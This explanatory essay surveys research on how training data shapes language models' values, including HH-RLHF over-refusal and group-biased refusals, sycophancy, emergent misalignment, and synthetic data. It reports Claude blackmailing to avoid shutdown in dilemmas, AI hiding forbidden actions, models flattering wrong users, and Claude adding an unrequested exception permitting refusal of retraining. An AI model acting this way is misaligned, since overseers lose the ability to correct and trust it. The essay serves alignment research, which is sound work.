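On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and commenters decide whether the writer, the other side, both or neither was in the wrong. This gave researchers a large, free supply of moral judgements. In 2020 Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi turned 32,000 of the stories and 625,000 judgements into the dataset Scruples. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the same forum for the longer examples in ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. They kept only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the cases that divide people. Researchers used both datasets to help train Delphi, a 2021 model that produced a moral judgement on any situation a user typed in.

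The forum's format limits what a model can learn from it. Commenters read one side of the story and assign blame for something that has already happened, whereas people who ask an assistant for advice often want to know what to do next. A model that can predict the verdicts might still tell a user who is at fault that they did nothing wrong.

### What the "harmless" answers contain

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reported that by 2024 more than 1,000 papers had cited HH-RLHF and developers had used it to train over 200 models. Of the 100 highly relevant papers it surveyed, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare methods of learning from preferences or cited it as background, so for many of its users HH-RLHF was a convenience dataset.

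The team also read about 4,200 conversations from the harmless part and classified the answers that workers had preferred. The model refused or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5% it failed, for example by repeating the question, and in 43.7% it gave an answer that was harmful but less so than the alternative.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models that had received no extensive safety training. Versions trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests, while versions trained on the whole dataset refused 44% to 62%. But training on the whole dataset also raised refusals of safe requests from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. These counts include some confused answers, because the program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

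Refusal rates differed by group. GPT-2 trained on the whole dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, where workers tried to provoke the model. When the team removed every conversation whose prompt named a group, GPT-2 refused less often for almost all the groups. This is good evidence that the model had learned to associate the names themselves with harm.

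### Neutral and agreeable models

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested four base models repeatedly during post-training to see when a model acquires its opinions. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference to how a small Llama model answered questions about immigration. When the model trained on WildChat, its neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When it trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, its neutral answers hardly increased, but its supportive answers rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and the support to synthetic answers tending to be too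 agreeable. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so they probably didn't intend either effect.

Preference training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback then changed the models' stances much less. The researchers call the change minimal, which is a little too strong, since two of the three training methods they tried with UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points. They say the changes were small because the two answers in a pair often differ in style but take the same stance. To test this, they had a model write pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on the supportive answers with DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, but support did not change with an older method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. So preference training can change a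 model's stances, but the ready-made pairs contain little that would make it do so.

Post-training may also make models more alike. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tested models on conflicts between social roles and found that post-training narrowed the reasons they gave to benevolence, security and universalism. Power and stimulation were absent throughout, although most leading models in the survey by Zhang and colleagues most closely resembled people who value both. A model's values apparently depend on whether it is asked for reasons in a dilemma, as in the first study, or for answers to a questionnaire, as in the second.

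### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) followed a much wider range of values through the training of Olmo 3, whose developers have published the data for every stage. The test, described in a longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, has 43,960 queries, each of which requires an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness and humor" or "mental health sensitivity". A second model compared Olmo's answer with 14 sample answers and rated it from 0 (very opposed) to 6 (very favourable) on both values. The value with the higher rating won. The researchers then gave each value the score that best explained its wins and losses, using the same formula with which preference models score answers.

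The base Olmo model complied with most requests, including harmful ones. During supervised fine-tuning, which included examples written to teach safety, values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age and developmental appropriateness" rose in the model's ranking of values. They fell again during preference training, while values such as "goal orientation" and "luxury" rose. Olmo also learned at this stage to validate what a user with psychosis told it. The final reinforcement learning stage changed the ranking very little, probably because it used only verifiable rewards.

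The fall in safety also appears outside this test. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when users presented them as part of a story. One reader of *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* suspected that the cause was training on pairs of answers written by other models, and that preference training would work better on answers close to Olmo's own.

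Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training did little. That seems to conflict with these findings, but Olmo's pairs were made differently, and the tests measured different things. A model can become more likely to comply with a dangerous request without changing its stance on immigration.

### Predicting the change from the data

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes without training the model. When a model reads an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. For every preference pair, the researchers subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. The average difference shows roughly which way the dataset would push the model. They used sample answers to make a similar list for each value, multiplied it with the dataset's list, and ranked the values by the result. For preference training, the correlation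 between the predicted and actual rankings of changes was 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions.

However, most of the change in preference training came from a drop in refusals. For many values, the sample answers that favoured them most strongly were refusals. A model can show respect for "intellectual property rights", for example, by declining to copy a book. If a model starts refusing less, its scores on all these values fall together, even if nothing else has changed. Sun and colleagues concluded that their method had probably detected the drop in refusals and little more.

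They therefore wrote a second version of the test with queries unlikely to lead to refusals and sample answers that never refused. The values that had been linked to refusing still tended to correlate, though less strongly, so there seems to be some broader tendency towards caution. The test can't show which separate values make it up.

The method also failed in some cases. Training Olmo on the harmless part of HH-RLHF made it less safe. The preferred answers there are safer than the rejected ones, but still much more harmful than what Olmo would have written itself. The same data had made GPT-2 refuse too much, so a dataset's effect depends partly on how the model behaves before training. The method could not predict the size of a change either, and for supervised fine-tuning, a simple comparison of texts worked better than using activations. Sun and colleagues call their results "somewhat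 inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple.

Dividing up the data gave clearer results. Training Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than training it on the whole dataset. WildChat evidently contains some conversations that make a model safer and others that make it less safe, and the model learns something like their average.

### Flattery learned from ratings

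People often like to hear that they are right, so their ratings can teach a model to flatter them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer workers preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively. The company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

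Raters can also reward confident mistakes. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check facts. The workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. In one test with two answers about American presidential elections, a preference model trained on their choices scored a fluent explanation with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

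In 2026 Myra Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit forum to test 11 models for flattery. They gave the models posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, studied what happens when developers train models for one value at a time. They combined four existing preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and had a model list the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred. The original judges had rejected the answer expressing honesty in 17,197 of the 31,483 pairs kept for that value, or 55%. The labels are imperfect, but these datasets evidently did little to reward expressions of honesty.

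The researchers trained eight models on each set of pairs and also instructed them to express that set's value. Related values, such as justice and fairness, rose together. Empathy and validation of the user increased whichever of the 15 values was targeted. Models trained for honesty or empathy refused harmful requests more often, while those trained for creativity refused them less often than even models trained for violence or deception.

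Training may have contributed less to these effects than the paper's title suggests. In the already post-trained version of Mistral, the chosen value appeared in 2.8% of answers at first, in 4.5% after training alone and in 42.9% with the instruction alone. The tests of validation and refusals used both, so much of the effect could come from the instruction. Validating a user's feelings is also milder than agreeing with false claims. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues provide more direct evidence of flattery from training. When they fine-tuned models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

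### Insecure code and broad misconduct

A dataset can teach behavior that has little to do with its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of answers to eight selected questions and about 6% of answers to a wider set.

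In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become misaligned. Since the code was the same, the model must have learned from what it implied about the assistant, which deceived users in the original dataset but did what they asked in the control. Cataloguing both datasets as "Python programming" would have missed this difference.

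Later experiments produced similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sport. Sun and colleagues compared these three datasets by their activations and found that they pushed a Llama model in almost the same direction. For another dataset, of faulty code, they could not predict from the texts that safety-related values would fall, but activations predicted the changes moderately well.

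### Predicting how one value affects another

In October 2026 Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured such side effects systematically. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, trained models on one value at a time, and tested how this changed their conduct on the others. If training raised a model's score on another value from a to a′, they recorded the side effect as

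(a′ − a) / (1 − a),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, counts as 0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the activations the values produced in a model predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45, about half the highest that any measure of this kind could have achieved. So a developer who trains a model to be tactful can't tell from the word "tactful" what else will change, but examining the model gives some indication. This is consistent with research on emergent misalignment, but it covers ordinary good values and not only harmful examples.

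Liu and colleagues also trained models on sets of six values. Models tended to keep to the six values better when their activations for those values were more alike, as measured after the researchers inserted a reply that violated the values into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43).

Their search for training data shows how uneven the public supply is. They searched six preference datasets for 4,000 pairs for each of the 66 values and found enough for only 49. In the four datasets that Arora and colleagues combined, 66,509 pairs differed in empathy but only 2,628 in discretion. But the number of pairs does not fully determine what a model learns. In the same study, models expressed justice in about half of their answers after training on 3,590 pairs, but curiosity in only 14% after training on 15,758.

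## Can data made for the purpose supply what the record lacks?

Six public preference datasets held too few examples for 17 of the 66 values that Liu and colleagues wanted to train. Developers can pay people to write the missing examples or have a model generate them. But people rarely write down some kinds of conduct, which leaves few real cases to base those examples on.

### What people seldom write down

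No count supports the following list, which is an argument from how records come about.

Avoiding harm, like other restraint, leaves little text, for example when a surgeon decides against an operation. Deliberation is mostly private. A jury, for instance, announces its verdict but keeps its discussion secret. An advice columnist who tells a reader to leave her husband seldom learns how she was living ten years later. A midwife can feel how a baby is lying but couldn't teach this skill in writing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of such skills in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Communities that settle disputes and pass down duties by word of mouth appear on the web mostly in outsiders' descriptions. No person has ever worked as thousands of simultaneous copies or had an employer offer to rewrite their values overnight, so even a complete record of human conduct would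 contain no example of an AI behaving well in those positions.

Some institutions collect evidence that the ordinary record lacks. Since 1976 NASA has gathered more than a million confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, many of them about accidents that almost happened. A model may also be able to handle a case missing from its training text by generalizing from related ones.

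### Counting coffee mugs

Researchers can test visual skills that people use but seldom describe, such as telling at a glance which cup stands behind another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers.

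People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while the models did the reverse. Longer reasoning hardly improved the models' performance on vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon was switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for consistently correct answers rose by 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 in vision.

This result would be expected if models had too little text from which to learn to see, but Kelly and colleagues did not test the effect of training data, so they did not show that missing data is the cause. A model might also lose detail when it converts a picture into numbers. The 73% share also depends on the choice of questions. The team kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered wrongly, and 58% of the final set came with a picture. If wrong answers had been spread evenly, about 58% of them would still have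 fallen on questions with pictures.

The models also differed widely. The team grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would answer every question in a set correctly on four tries each. The estimate for the vision sets was 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62% for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can evidently improve a model's vision a good deal, whether or not they do it with new data.

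### Asking people for what is missing

Developers can ask for the missing material if people have it and are willing to share it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Sony did this, collecting 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas to test whether vision systems work equally well for everyone. Participants consented to this use and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face, as *Gender Shades* had to do with gender. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their pay, which for the median participant was 12 times the local minimum wage.

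About 45% of the pictures come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in the detection dataset COCO. Tests with the new pictures confirmed known biases and revealed others, including lower accuracy for older people.

But the collection is too small to settle many of the comparisons it was designed for. Its labels for age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produce 1,234 combinations, and the median combination has nine pictures. If a system fails on one of nine, its true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. The collection is also meant only for testing and is about a thousandth the size of Microsoft's withdrawn celebrity dataset, so a developer who uses it to find a bias needs other pictures to train the bias away.

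Convenience played some part in the FHIBE dataset too. The team recruited people through data companies and let them send photographs they already had, some from as early as 2011. Only 0.3% of the pictures come from low-income countries. In its account of the project, also called *FHIBE*, the team recalls assuming that following established ethical advice would not be so difficult, but doing so took more than three years.

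Preference data can also come from a wider range of people. About 20 workers supplied most of the early data for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Each participant first completed a survey, so researchers can connect the ratings to the person who gave them. Some models rose or fell several places in the ranking depending on where the raters lived.

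More varied raters don't help much if all the answers they compare are alike. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 models. Suppose each answer a model writes has a 5% chance of taking a traditional view of family life. Four answers written separately will include at least one such view

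1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

of the time. In the other 81% of comparisons, a traditional rater has nothing suitable to choose, and the ratings can't reveal what that person wanted. The team's remedy was to ask a model for several answers at once that reflect different values. Training methods then learned people's differing preferences better. The team used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries.

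In both datasets, language models wrote every answer. The participants could choose among the models' ideas or reject them all, but the text a new model learns to imitate contains nothing that only the participants knew.

### Seven scholars and a year

Another approach is to decide what good answers should be like and have experts write them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project of this kind based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Senior scholars drew up principles that require answers to do more than quote scripture. An answer should, for instance, separate points on which scholars agree from points on which they legitimately differ, and leave a matter open where the tradition does.

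Seven experts then spent about a year asking existing models questions. When at least one model's answer was unacceptable, they wrote a better one, corrected a model's answer or approved one that was good enough. This produced 2,782 example answers in Arabic and English, on subjects from theology to medicine and finance. Pairing good answers with rejected ones gave 5,386 preference pairs with little extra work.

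The team added the example answers to a small model's ordinary post-training data, where they made up roughly one example in a thousand. In a blind comparison, three senior scholars preferred this model in 51.3% of judgements and the one trained without the examples in 14.4%, and called the rest ties or joint failures. A tiny share of well-chosen examples can therefore change a model's answers noticeably. Adding the preference pairs made no clear difference, perhaps because the preferred answer in 91% of them was one the experts had written or revised, so the pairs added little new information.

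The judges had also led the writing of the principles, the training examples and the test questions. Their verdict shows that the model moved towards what they wanted, and Sencar and colleagues do not claim that the data represent what Muslims in general believe. Even these three often disagreed about particular answers, with an agreement score of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The new model's answers were more than twice as long as the old one's, and longer answers tended to win. Some questions need the extra explanation, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference was for length alone.

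A written framework also passes on its authors' blind spots. The experts dropped a few questions because they could not agree on the answers, so the model got no examples for some of the most contested cases. Language models wrote nearly a fifth of the example answers, which the experts approved without changes.

The method is also slow. At the same pace, these seven experts would need about 750 years to write as many example answers as Olmo's developers used.

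### Documents about animals

Language models can write documents much faster than people can. In April 2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals* reported a test of whether a few thousand generated documents could give a model a value, in this case compassion for animals. The researchers chose animals partly because ordinary post-training includes little about them, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

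The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, write reports and policy papers from a template with slots for the institution, the subject and the style of reasoning. The documents presented concern for animals as something that competent institutions take into account and that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop, without ever instructing the reader to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers also generated questions with compassionate answers. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on each kind of text, then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives the scores in per cent on a 26-question test about animal welfare.

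| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents worked far better at first, but their advantage had disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. Part of the early lead may come from quantity, since the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density.

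The score also varied with the model that wrote the documents. With the same template, documents from Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. The researchers suggest that Gemini's documents were better, but the model that marked the test was also Gemini (2.5 Flash-Lite), and it may have given higher marks to writing like its own. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

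The fading seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose documents about well-behaved AI systems still had a strong effect after post-training. The researchers who used the animal documents suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues started from base models, while the animal documents were used to train a model that was already a finished assistant.

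### Advice instead of rehearsals

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) deals with conduct that has no human precedent. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper, published in May 2026, reports several attempts to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

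| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like those in the test lowered the test score but did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct. The team considers such training risky because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem. The advice data did improve the audit results, even though in those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises.

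Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice with Anthropic's constitution as a guide, so the model could already reason well about such dilemmas when shown the relevant passage. The training apparently taught it to do so unprompted, moving it from describing a value to acting on it. This is encouraging for values that models have read about and don't apply, but it isn't evidence that a model can write down wisdom it never had.

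The team also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the compassion for animals had faded. But that later training also aimed at harmlessness, so it was an easier test of whether the improvement would last than unrelated training would have been.

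Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a more sober assessment from the same company in December. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He added that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on the obvious data changed little beyond the test, and who warn that their dilemmas and audits cover only some of the situations a model may meet.

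There is some evidence that data made for the purpose can help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the team worked on failures that public benchmarks could already measure, which excluded any that nobody had learned to measure.

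### Is synthetic data a new convenience?

Developers who generate their data choose its subject deliberately, but they often generate it with whatever model is most convenient, usually one they already use. Synthetic data resembles ImageNet in this mix of planning and convenience.

A model that writes training data can pass its habits to the model trained on it, even when the text looks harmless. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd traits that Google's Gemini models had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. They traced both largely to the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Presumably the teacher's other answers carried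 the same traits in a form that a filter could not detect.

This is a problem for the plan that Aydin and colleagues propose, in which existing models would rewrite the whole training corpus to reflect chosen values. They argue that learning from a well-behaved teacher model is safe as long as nobody is trying to manipulate the teacher. But a new model trained only on the rewritten corpus would probably inherit the teacher's unnoticed habits along with its values.

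A model that generates training data may also change what the data teaches. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would make an AI's acceptance of correction seem natural, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that nobody had requested, which allowed a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. This is one user's anecdote, and the training might have failed without the exception, but a developer who doesn't read the generated instructions would miss such a change.

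Synthetic data can be much less of a convenience when it is made carefully. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each answer in their advice data and then rewrite it using the relevant part of the constitution. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data.

Rewriting can't supply facts that the writer doesn't have. A model can produce a thousand stories in which a daughter moves her father into a care home and both are glad of it five years later. These stories reflect predictions the model learned to make from the existing record. To find out how such decisions usually turn out, someone would have to survey many families, then survey them again five years later.
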